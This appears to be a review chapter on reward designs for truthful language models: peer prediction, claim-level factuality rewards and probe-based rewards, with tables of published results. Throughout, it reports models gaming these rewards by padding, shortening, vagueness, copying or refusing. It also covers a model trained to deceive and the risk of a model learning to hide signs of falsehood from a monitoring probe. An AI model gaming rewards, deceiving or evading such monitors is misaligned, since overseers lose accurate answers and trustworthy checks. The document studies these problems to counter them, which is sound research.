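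Calculating the expected gain doesn't require the correct answer, but it relies on the model's estimates of what the user means and how they will reply. If the model wrongly assigns 99% probability to football and splits the rest between the other two sports, no question can have an expected gain above about 0.09 bits, so the model will probably answer without asking.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues propose expected gain as a framework for handling uncertainty, not as a training reward. In *Agentic Conversational Search with Contextualized Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Mo, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to ask for clarification or decline when appropriate. Their reward includes a term called information gain, but it measures only how much of the correct answer appears in the retrieved text. A separate term is 1 if the agent takes the action labeled in the dataset and −0.5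 otherwise. The agent therefore learns to copy the annotators' decisions about when to ask, without estimating how much information a particular question would provide.

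## Rewards for agreement between models when no answer key exists

Many questions have no checked answer to train on. Rewarding agreement among one model's own samples avoids the need for one, but it reinforces whatever the model already tends to say. Peer prediction instead rewards each source according to how much its reports reveal about a different source's reports. Researchers designed it for people giving opinions that no one can verify, such as restaurant reviews.

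*Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes how the first version, from 2005, worked. If one diner calls a restaurant good, the designer calculates how likely a second diner is to agree, say 70%, and scores that prediction against the second diner's actual report. This works like a scoring rule for stated confidence, with a peer's report in place of the true answer. If everyone else is honest, an honest report produces the best prediction and so earns the highest score. But the designer must know in advance how the diners' opinions are related.

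### Why raw agreement isn't enough

Suppose two models judge whether claims are true. Half the claims are true, and each model is right 80% of the time, with errors independent of the other's. The table gives the probability of each pair of verdicts.

| | Model B: "true" | Model B: "false" |
|---|---|---|
| Model A: "true" | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| Model A: "false" | 0.16 | 0.34 |

The models agree on 68% of claims. If the reward were raw agreement, they could raise it to 100% by always saying "true".

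Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, propose paying each reporter the mutual information between its reports and a peer's:

$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log_2\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

If two models always say "true", one cell of the table is 1 and the others are 0, so the sum is 1 × log<sub>2</sub>(1/1) = 0 bits, compared with about 0.10 bits for the honest pair. The sum is 0 because model B's report never varies, so model A's report gives no information about it.

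The data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory, implies that reporters can never raise the mutual information with a peer's reports by garbling their beliefs, meaning that they change them by some rule or at random before reporting them. Honest reporting therefore gets at least as much reward as any garbling, whatever the peer does. For example, if model A changes half of its "false" verdicts to "true" at random, the reward drops from 0.10 to 0.03 bits.

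### Paying from a limited number of questions

A developer sees the models' reports but not the probabilities in the table, so mutual information has to be estimated from the reports. With only a few reports, the estimate rewards noise. If two models answer two questions by flipping coins, there is a one in four chance that each says "true" once and "false" once. Their reports then look perfectly related and get a reward of 1 bit, so the average reward is 0.25 bits even though the reports contain no information.

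No formula based on a fixed number of questions can remove this bias. With *k* questions, the average payment is the sum of the payments for every possible set of reports, each weighted by a product of *k* probabilities from the table. The average is therefore a polynomial of degree at most *k*, as Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*. Mutual information contains logarithms and isn't a polynomial, so the average payment can't equal it.

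In *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, Kong (2019) solved the problem with a different measure, the determinant of the table. For a two-by-two table, it is the product of the two cells where the models agree minus the product of the two where they disagree. The determinant is 0.34² − 0.16² = 0.09 for the honest pair and zero for two models whose reports are unrelated. Garbling multiplies it by a number between −1 and 1, which is one half in the example above. The square of the determinant is a polynomial of degree four, so a payment can match it on average.

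To calculate the payment, the developer splits the questions into two batches, counts the pairs of verdicts in each, and multiplies the two determinants. Suppose there are eight questions. In the first batch, both models say "true" twice and "false" twice. In the second, both say "true" twice and "false" once, and on the last question only model A says "true". The payment is

$$\det\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}\times\det\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = 4 \times 2 = 8$$

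Two models that always say "true" receive a reward of 0 × 0 = 0. Squaring the determinant of a single batch wouldn't work, because chance deviations in either direction would become positive rewards.

Aznag and colleagues show that yes-or-no reports need at least four questions. With three or fewer, the only payment that satisfies the requirements averages zero for everyone. With four or five, the squared determinant is the only measure that works (apart from rescaling), and with six, others also work. Kong has since extended the result to reports with *n* options, which need at least 2*n* questions.

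Four questions are enough to make the average reward correct, but individual rewards are very noisy. In the best four-question version, a pair receives 8/3 if each reporter gives each answer twice and the two either always agree or always disagree. It loses 4/3 if each of the four possible pairs of answers occurs once, and otherwise gets nothing. The honest pair above would get nothing about 84% of the time, and its average reward would be only 0.13. Another rule, based on the Brier score, needs only three questions on average, but a reporter can increase its reward by giving answers that prolong the questioning.

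### Peer Elicitation Games

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applied the determinant payment to language models. A generator, Qwen2.5-7B, answers multiple-choice questions, and three discriminators judge whether each answer is correct. The discriminators are Qwen2.5-7B, a DeepSeek chat model and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Each discriminator's reward is the sum of its determinant payments with the other two over a batch of eight questions. The generator's reward depends on the discriminators' majority verdict.

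Over ten rounds, the method adjusts the probabilities the models give to each verdict to increase the rewards. It doesn't retrain the models. The table gives accuracy in percent. The best rival is whichever of four other ways of ranking answers did best, also with a majority vote.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5 discriminator, before | Majority vote, before | Best rival | Majority vote, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
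| ARC-Easy | 90.4 | 84.2 | 88.6 | 91.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 82.9 | 70.7 | 78.0 | 87.0 |
| MMLU | 62.7 | 50.8 | 60.0 | 70.7 |
| GPQA | 16.1 | 9.2 | 18.1 | 22.5 |

The method beats the best rival by 3 to 11 points, partly because the rivals' majority votes were mostly less accurate than Qwen2.5 alone. It beats Qwen2.5 alone by 1 to 8 points. On GPQA, its final accuracy is still below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. Chen and colleagues also note that the method beats the 56% that the much larger LLaMA-65B scored on ARC-Challenge, but Qwen2.5 already beat that score before any adjustment.

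The two weaker discriminators improved most. On MMLU they rose from 42% and 46% to 69%, while Qwen2.5 rose from 63% to 68%. All three ended within a point of each other, and they may have learned partly by moving towards each other's verdicts. Kong's proof assumes that a reporter applies one fixed strategy to every question, but here the models adjust their verdicts on the same questions over several rounds. A model can therefore learn its peers' verdicts on a particular question, which helps when the peers are right, but the proof does not establish what happens when they are wrong.

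### A training reward for free text

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used peer prediction to train a model on free-text answers, for which a table of verdicts isn't practical. A separate language model, the "expert", estimates how likely one participant's answer is with and without seeing another's. If $A_s$ is the answer to be scored and $A_t$ is a peer's answer, the score is

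$$\log P(A_t \mid A_s) - \log P(A_t)$$

If the expert's probabilities are accurate, the average score is the mutual information between the answers. The expert's estimates replace the counts, so the quality of the reward depends on those estimates.

Qiu and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then used DPO to train it on 120,000 pairs of answers with high and low peer-prediction scores. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Using a 7-billion-parameter model as an ordinary judge worked less well.

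Small experts sometimes did better than large ones. In another test, the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a strong expert can work out much of the answer itself, so a peer's answer adds little. When the 7-billion-parameter model judged answers directly, the correlation rose to 0.24. Peer prediction is therefore most attractive when no capable judge is available.

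These results are weaker evidence about hallucination than about deception. The same training had little effect on an ordinary Llama model that hadn't been trained to deceive. The correlation between scores and accuracy was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. A reward that favours less accurate answers about general knowledge could make hallucination worse.

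### When peers share the same misconception

The proofs show that the reward favours honest reporting, but an honest report can be false. A model that has learned a popular myth as fact and reports it as true is truthful in Chen and colleagues' sense. The reward favours accuracy only if the models' errors are independent given the truth. In that case, only the truth connects their verdicts, so a model can't predict its peer's verdict without some information about the truth.

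The two-model example shows what happens when that assumption fails. The last column gives the squared determinant, rescaled to a maximum of 1.

| Errors | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B | Mutual information | Squared determinant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 80% | 80% | 0.10 bits | 0.13 |
| Identical | 80% | 80% | 1.00 bit | 1.00 |
| A corrects all its errors | 100% | 80% | 0.28 bits | 0.36 |

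When the models share every error, the reward, measured in bits, rises about tenfold with no gain in accuracy. If model A then corrects its errors, its reward falls by nearly three-quarters. A model that has learned both the truth and the myth its peers repeat can give only one verdict, and it gets a higher reward for repeating the myth.

Chen and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that the discriminators run and process their inputs separately. This prevents them from copying each other within a round, but they could still have learned the same myth from similar training data. Two of the three discriminators are also related, since DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was built from a Qwen2.5 model.

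Studies of shared errors also suggest that models don't make mistakes independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%.

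A natural remedy is to use models from different families. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty remains approximately optimal in a large and varied enough pool even if the participants start with different beliefs, but their theorem doesn't cover errors that the whole pool shares. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 models from five families, using classifiers on each model's internal activations to detect whether it accepted a claim. With one type of classifier, pairing models across families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

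Qiu and colleagues also respond to the concern that their method simply rewards the majority. The method detected deception when honest and deceptive models were equal in number and came from different families. However, in a test with four copies of Llama and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher once at least two of the copies were deceptive. The method worked better with a much smaller expert. Their theorems cover one participant deviating at a time, and the paper leaves collusion as an open problem.

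Models can also agree because of something irrelevant. Kong mentions participants who collude to report the first letter of each question without reading it, which would give their reports high mutual information. For reviews of scientific papers, Lu and colleagues reduce this problem by showing the predicting model the paper's abstract first, so a review earns credit only for what it adds to the abstract. This works when a developer can identify the shared shortcut and write it down, which is harder for an unknown misconception.

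### Telling truth from its opposite

If model A says "false" whenever it believes "true" and "true" whenever it believes "false", both determinants in the eight-question example change sign, so their product is still 8. Mutual information doesn't change either. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that no truthful payment rule can make honesty strictly better than every such relabelling unless the designer has prior knowledge of how the reports are related. They therefore aim only to make honesty better than every strategy that isn't a relabelling.

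Chen and colleagues make a complete reversal unlikely by starting with models that are already close to truthful and keeping each update small. But the updates also preserve any misconception that the models share at the start.

Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. They ask two models to judge a claim and its opposite separately, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. On three datasets covering reading comprehension, textual entailment and film reviews, 8–37% of the claims that typical pairs of models both accepted were false. The check could prove error rates of at least 2–11% on these datasets. On simple factual statements, under 3% of the claims both models accepted were false.

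The check finds no problem if both models accept only the false claim, because their verdicts are consistent. Gorbett and colleagues prove that unlabelled verdicts alone can't distinguish this shared error from agreement on the truth. A few questions with known answers would expose a model that calls every true claim false and every false claim true, but not a false belief that the models share about a topic the questions don't cover.

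## Long answers with many claims

A biography may contain thirty claims, and no answer key lists everything that a good one could include. A developer can still compare each claim with documents instead of relying on agreement between models. It is harder to combine the thirty results into one reward without teaching the model to write less.

### From an answer to a score

FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, established the usual procedure for scoring the accuracy of long answers. A language model splits an answer into claims, a search finds passages about each one, and a language model decides whether the passages support it. The score is the share of supported claims. For example, "Alan Turing was an American mathematician born in London in 1912" contains four claims and scores 75% because only the nationality is false. VeriScore, a later version, extracts only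 verifiable claims and searches the web instead of Wikipedia.

The checker also makes mistakes. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *BALTO*, had people review its output on 90 answers. It had found 89% of the claims, and 81% of the claims it judged false were false.

Even with a perfect checker, the share of true claims is a bad reward on its own. An answer with one true claim scores 100%, while an answer with four true claims and one false one scores 80%. Adding a claim raises the expected share only if the new claim is more likely to be true than the existing claims are on average, so a model that has made one certain claim can't gain by adding another.

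Besides writing less, a model can exploit this reward by replacing precise claims with vague ones or by changing the subject. In an early experiment for *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work weren't readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

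If the reward is the share of sentences supported by reference passages in the prompt, a model can also raise it by copying from those passages. Suppose the passages support 80% of the sentences a model writes itself. Replacing half of its sentences with copied ones raises the share to 90%, although the sentences it still writes itself are no more reliable. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) found that training on this reward produced such shortcuts.

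### Adding detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues tried to prevent these exploits by adding two terms to the reward. If an answer makes *T* claims and the checker supports *F* of them, the reward is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda\log(1+F) + \mu\,W$$

The second term rewards detail, with diminishing returns. *W* is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one that the original model wrote, and 0 otherwise, so the last term rewards relevance and general quality. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

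They added 1 to *T* to avoid dividing by zero, but this also makes short answers less attractive. An answer with one true claim now scores 0.50, while one with four true claims and one false claim scores 0.67. After *n* true claims and no false ones, another claim raises the expected score if its chance of being true is above *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 50% after one claim and 90% after nine.

GRPO needs scores for many answers, and the original VeriScore took about two minutes to score each one. The researchers ran its steps in parallel, which cut the time to under five seconds. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and tested it on six sets of questions that call for long answers. The table shows averages per answer. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

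| Reward | Share supported | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Share only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Share and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Share and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

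In the paper's main result, the hallucination rate fell by 23.1 percentage points and answers became 23% more detailed. That model was rewarded for relevance and for the share of its claims that were supported, with λ set to 0, so the detail term did not cause the increase in detail. Training on the share alone also increased the number of supported claims, perhaps because of the 1 in the share's denominator.

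Adding the detail term without the relevance term gave the highest share of supported claims, and more supported claims than rewarding the share alone. It also gave the lowest win rate, because the model padded its answers with general facts that had little to do with the question. A developer who looked only at accuracy and the number of true claims would have seen the two worst rewards for relevance as successive improvements, with the worst one looking best.

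DPO on pairs of more and less accurate answers was almost as accurate as the new reward, with 67.8% of claims supported and 25.7 supported claims per answer, but its win rate was only 37.8%. The new reward therefore improves on DPO mostly in relevance. Supervised fine-tuning on the most accurate of ten sampled answers reached 55.9% of claims supported and cut the number of supported claims per answer to 17.5.

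*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar combination. Its method checks answers against a list of facts prepared in advance and adds a reward for general quality, but it penalizes excessive length instead of rewarding detail.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues relied on language models throughout the evaluation and did no human checks because of the cost. But they used different models for training and evaluation, which makes it less likely that the gains reflect the quirks of one judge model.

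### Requiring an answer without errors

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) removed partial credit. Its reward, Binary RAR (retrieval-augmented reward), is 1 if a checker finds no contradiction between the answer and retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. The researchers collected up to ten web pages for each training question in advance. During training, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model compared the whole answer with the eight most relevant excerpts, without splitting it into claims. This made the check two to four times as fast as VeriScore.

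The table gives results for Qwen3-8B in percent. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to general requests, and the last column averages ten tests of instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and coding.

| Training | False claims, long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval | Ten general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.9 | 60.2 | 55.7 | 61.2 |
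| DPO | 53.4 | 57.2 | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| Reward from a general quality judge | 65.4 | 58.4 | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| VeriScore reward | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 | 62.2 |

Long-form hallucination fell from 61.9% to 37.5%, a reported relative reduction of 39.3%. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of true claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The answers became much shorter mainly because the model left out false claims.

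Binary RAR beats VeriScore by only about three points on long answers and by more on general quality. But the VeriScore reward in this comparison seems to have lacked the relevance term that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had found necessary. Chen, Asai and colleagues also stopped training if a model lost more than 10% on any general test, which helps explain why the models kept their general skills.

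For short answers, Binary RAR gives "I don't know" the same reward as a correct answer. Because any attempt could be wrong, a model that maximized only this reward would abstain unless it was certain. On PopQA, a set of questions about less popular subjects, the trained model declined 55.2% of questions. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, while right answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. The model still answered many questions it was likely to get wrong, so something other than the reward kept it from abstaining more often.

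### Why the original model's habits matter

The penalty for drifting from the original model kept the model answering. As with certainty rewards, the ideal solution multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where β is the weight of the penalty. All error-free answers have a reward *r* of 1, so they get the same multiplier. If a detailed error-free answer was originally twice as likely as a short one, it stays twice as likely. On this basis, the ICML 2026 version of *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* argues that Binary RAR makes answers with errors less likely while preserving the distribution of error-free ones.

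But the argument applies to individual answers and doesn't guarantee that the average length stays the same. If each claim has a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, an answer with two claims is free of errors 81% of the time, while an answer with ten claims is free of errors only 35% of the time (0.9<sup>10</sup>).

Suppose the original model writes ten claims in 80% of its answers and two claims in the other 20%. If training removes every answer with an error and keeps the error-free answers in their original proportions, two-claim answers rise from 20% to 37% of those that remain. Short answers become more common even though training doesn't favor them over error-free long answers.

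Training can also differ from the ideal solution. When Chen, Asai and colleagues set β to 0.001 in one experiment, the model earned the reward with very short, uninformative answers. Raising β to 0.003 prevented this. In theory, error-free answers keep their relative probabilities at any β above zero, so the theory doesn't explain why the two values gave different results. The conference paper's summary for general readers goes too far in saying that models "can't cheat by giving vaguer or shorter answers".

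The check also misses some false claims because it looks only for contradictions. A false claim about an obscure person passes if none of the eight excerpts mentions the subject. This leniency makes it easier for long answers to earn the reward, but it also leaves made-up claims unpenalized when they are hard to look up.

### Shorter answers after training

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, used a stricter version in which an answer earned a reward of 1 only if the reference material supported every claim. They subtracted up to 0.2 each for formatting errors and lack of detail, and didn't penalize drift from the original model.

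Answers became shorter on all three long-answer benchmarks. The published claim counts and accuracies imply the following numbers of true and false claims per answer, before and after training.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B, true | Qwen3-4B, false | MiMo-7B, true | MiMo-7B, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding (questions about a supplied text) | 7.1 → 3.9 | 1.4 → 0.3 | 12.1 → 5.1 | 2.1 → 0.3 |
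| FActScore (biographies) | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 | 3.8 → 3.1 | 15.9 → 8.2 |
| LongFact (general topics) | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 | 19.7 → 14.5 | 3.6 → 1.4 |

The training was clearly worthwhile on biographies, where most of the original claims were false. Qwen3-4B made more true claims than before. On the other two benchmarks, where 84–90% of its claims were already true, it lost about three true claims for every false one removed.

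The penalty for lack of detail was probably too small to stop the answers from shrinking. If each claim is 90% likely to be true, an answer with one claim has an expected reward of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. An answer with ten claims avoids the penalty but earns only 0.35 on average. The penalty would have to exceed 0.55 for the longer answer to have the higher expected reward. Wang and colleagues tried three ways to keep the answers from shrinking and found that each had drawbacks.

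Qwen3-4B's share of biographies with no false claims rose from 5.0% to 44.2%, but this measure counts a refusal as error-free. The model refused about 30% of the questions, so most of the rise came from refusals. Refusing was also easier to learn than answering correctly. On TriviaQA, MiMo's wrong answers fell sharply in the first 40 training steps, and its right answers rose noticeably only after that.

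Other skills changed unevenly. On the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, MiMo's accuracy rose from 39.2% to 52.5%, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 50.0% to 47.5%. Wang and colleagues suspect that their own training data were worse than the data Qwen's developers used.

### Credit for each statement

GRPO gives every token the same advantage when the whole answer receives one score. In a sample of financial answers, Li and colleagues found that 2.8% of tokens were wrong on average, so a penalty for the whole answer falls on about 35 other tokens for every wrong one. Rewarding or penalizing each claim separately avoids this.

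*On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called RLFH. The model being trained splits its own answer into statements and compares them with Wikipedia passages. It labels each statement as correct, correct but hedged, vague, wrong but hedged, or wrong, and rates how informative the statement is from 1 to 5. The truth reward is positive for correct statements and negative for false or unverifiable ones. Both the reward and the penalty are larger for more informative statements, so an error about a central fact is penalized more than an error about a detail.

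The method gives this reward at the last token of each statement. Each sentence also gets a second reward that grows with the logarithm of its total informativeness, which discourages both empty sentences and sentences overloaded with facts. Informativeness here is a subjective rating by the model, not a count of bits.

Wen and colleagues tested whether the finer feedback helped by giving the same kind of reward to whole answers, sentences or statements. The table shows the average share of supported claims on HotpotQA, SQuAD and biographies.

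| Model | Original | Whole answers | Sentences | Statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.8% | 65.1% | 65.5% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 63.9% | 64.7% | 66.9% | 68.6% |

Statement-level feedback was best for both models, but the gains were modest. The next-best method for Llama, supervised fine-tuning on accurate answers, reached 65.3%, but it cut the number of true claims per biography from 17.6 to 5.7, while RLFH left it at 17.3. With RLFH, Qwen answered 59% of the requests instead of 73%, and its biographies contained fewer true claims (17.5, down from 20.9) and fewer false ones (15.5, down from 23.1).

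Letting a model judge its own answers takes few resources, but the model could make an error and then approve it, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. The Wikipedia passages limit this risk as long as the model reads them correctly. An outside judge was not necessarily better. When DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B judged Llama's answers, true claims per biography fell to 5.7 and 6.8, respectively.

### Balancing credit within an answer

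BALTO, the method of Li and colleagues, assigns advantages directly to tokens. A separate model marks the smallest wrong part of each false claim. In "total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024", for instance, it might mark only "11.4%". If an answer has $N^-$ wrong tokens and $N^+$ tokens in supported claims, the advantages are

$$A = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{for a wrong token} \\ N^-/N^+ & \text{for a token in a supported claim} \\ 0 & \text{for any other token} \end{cases}$$

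In an answer with three wrong tokens and 60 supported ones, each wrong token gets −1 and each supported token gets +0.05, so the adjustments sum to zero. An answer with no errors gets no adjustment, which removes the incentive to pad it with safe facts.

Li and colleagues compared BALTO with ordinary GRPO under two rewards, one given only to answers without false claims and the other equal to the share of claims that are true. They also tested FSPO, a method from *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025). Their version of FSPO scores the whole answer but reverses the advantage of true claims in bad answers and false claims in good ones. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of answers with no false claims, and the second is the percentage with at least as many claims as the original model's answer.

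| Method | RAGTruth, 8B | FinLLM-Eval, 8B | RAGTruth, 4B | FinLLM-Eval, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3 | 40.4 / 100 | 34.6 / 100 | 62.2 / 100 | 57.1 / 100 |
| GRPO, no false claims | 89.8 / 55.6 | 90.2 / 39.1 | 89.8 / 21.3 | 82.0 / 23.3 |
| GRPO, share of true claims | 92.0 / 73.8 | 91.7 / 51.1 | 93.1 / 50.9 | 78.2 / 43.6 |
| FSPO | 73.1 / 84.9 | 59.4 / 82.0 | 87.3 / 57.3 | 77.4 / 42.9 |
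| BALTO | 98.4 / 71.1 | 92.5 / 57.9 | 94.0 / 56.7 | 88.7 / 42.1 |

BALTO had the most error-free answers in every column, but many of its answers contained fewer claims than before. The researchers multiply the two percentages to get a combined score. BALTO beat the other training methods on this score, but it lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's score from 62.2 to 53.3 on RAGTruth and from 57.1 to 37.3 on FinLLM-Eval.

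The combined score is somewhat unfair to every trained model because it counts all claims, including false ones. A model that deletes an error can therefore lose credit for informativeness. A count of true claims would show how much useful content was lost.

These results also complicate the case for all-or-nothing rewards, since removing partial credit evidently doesn't by itself stop a model from writing less. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that a reward for error-free answers preserved content better than VeriScore did. Here, an all-or-nothing reward shortened answers more than rewarding the share of true claims did. The tasks differed, though, and the reward here also counted claims that the documents don't mention as errors.

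Li and colleagues also varied the positive credit for supported tokens, using the 8-billion-parameter model on FinLLM-Eval. Removing the credit lowered the share of error-free answers from 92.5% to 78.2% and the share of answers that kept their number of claims from 57.9% to 36.1%. Fixing it at +1 raised the share that kept their number of claims to 77.4% but lowered the error-free share to 49.6%, because the many supported tokens outweighed the few wrong ones.

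Marking supported tokens as wrong hurts the method more than missing errors does. The combined score fell from 53.6 to 48.7 when the researchers hid 20% of the wrong tokens from training, and to 33.2 when they marked 20% of the supported tokens as wrong.

### Confidence in each claim

A model can also leave a doubtful claim in its answer and warn the reader about it. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) describes a method that splits an answer into claims, trains the model to give each one a confidence that matches its accuracy, and uses those confidences to decide what to include. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) found that scoring claims generally works better than scoring whole sentences, which supports using claims as the unit.

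Sentences are easier to mark, but they can be partly true. The log score can handle this. If a fraction *y* of a sentence's claims are true and the model states a confidence of *q*, the score is

$$y\log q + (1-y)\log(1-q)$$

which is highest at *q* = *y*. A sentence with three true claims and one false one should therefore get 75%. *LoVeC* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train stated confidence in long answers and reports that the skill carried over to unfamiliar datasets and to short answers.

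Confidence rewards can also lead a model to leave out content. With natural logarithms, a claim stated with accurate 75% confidence earns −0.56 on average, one stated with accurate 99% confidence earns −0.06, and an omitted claim earns 0. If training adds up these scores over an answer, the model scores highest by writing nothing. As with short answers, the remedies are to apply the reward only to the stated confidence or to add a separate reward for true and relevant content.

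All these methods need a verdict on every claim or sentence, but Wu and colleagues trained their model to flag uncertain steps in its mathematical solutions using only whether the final answer was right. The model writes the complete solution and highlights the steps it doubts, because replacing a step with "I don't know" would make the rest hard to follow. Only the steps in the final solution count, not the private reasoning before it, where a model may state an idea and then correct it.

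A single wrong final answer doesn't show which step failed, but over many solutions, a kind of step that appears mostly in failures should end up with low confidence. Flagging individual steps raised the small model's ratio of right to wrong content, averaged over all confidence thresholds, by about 20%, compared with about 2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Declining whole answers had multiplied the small model's ratio by about 2.2, so locating an error is evidently harder than detecting that an answer contains one.

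This approach suits mathematics because the steps lead to one answer that a program can check. The claims in a biography don't lead to a single answer, and a wrong birthplace doesn't affect whether the list of publications is right.

### Rewards from a model's internal signals

Checking claims with web searches is slow and expensive. A cheaper way is to examine the model's internal activity, which can contain signs that a claim is false even when the wording is confident. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, describes a reward based on these signs in *Features as Rewards* (2026).

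Researchers first had Gemini 2.5 use web searches to check claims made by the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. They used the verdicts to train probes, which are small classifiers that read Gemma 3's internal activations. One probe finds claims that might be false, and another judges whether they are. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma 3 corrects or withdraws it mid-answer. Two more probes score the correction or withdrawal, and those scores are the reward.

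About 360 steps of training cost roughly $2,500. The same budget would have paid for three to five steps if Gemini with web searches had been the judge. Goodfire estimates that the probes are about 90 times cheaper per correction.

On 999 test prompts, the complete system reduced hallucination by 58%, and the trained model did as well as the original on standard benchmarks. But most of the reduction depended on running the probes while the model wrote:

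- **The model's own writing.** About 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place.
- **Fewer later errors.** About 35 points came from the effect of corrections on the rest of the answer, since a model that has corrected an early error is less likely to build on it. The original model got a reduction of 24.9% from this effect without any training.
- **The corrections themselves.** About 12.5 points came from fixing or withdrawing individual claims.

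The full 58% reduction also required sampling 32 possible corrections and choosing the best. Running the trained model without the probes should give a reduction closer to 10%.

Training a model against a detector can make the detector unreliable. If a model earns reward whenever a probe detects no sign of falsehood, it might learn to hide the sign and keep making false claims. The developer could then no longer rely on the probe for rewards or monitoring. To guard against this, Goodfire ran the probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the trained model's text, so the trained model can't earn reward by changing its own activations.

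The trained model can still learn to write text that makes the frozen copy's probes give a good score to a false claim. Goodfire found no sign that this had made the probes useless. The probes worked equally well on the trained model's activations, and choosing among more samples by their scores continued to improve the corrections. This evidence is encouraging, but it covers only 360 steps on one model, and longer training would give the model more opportunity to exploit the probes' mistakes. Occasional web checks of claims that the probes accept would show whether the scores are still accurate.

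## Whether a model's uncertainty can be measured

Rewards based on uncertainty measure it using token probabilities, the model's stated confidence, agreement between samples, or probes such as Goodfire's. These measures can give different results for the same answer, and errors in the chosen measure carry over into the reward.

### Several numbers for one answer

Suppose someone asks a model for a man's birthday and it replies "He was born on 3 July". The table gives hypothetical values for four measures of the model's confidence.

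| Measure | What it captures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | The chance of the model writing exactly these words | 4% |
| Sample agreement | The share of sampled answers with the same meaning | 30% |
| Stated confidence | The number the model writes next to its answer | 90% |
| Probe | A classifier's estimate from the model's activations | 20% |

The first two values are compatible, because the model can word the same date in many ways and the probabilities of those wordings add up to 30%. The model generates its stated confidence as text, so it may not match the other numbers unless the model is trained to make it match. The probe's estimate depends on the examples its developer trained it on.

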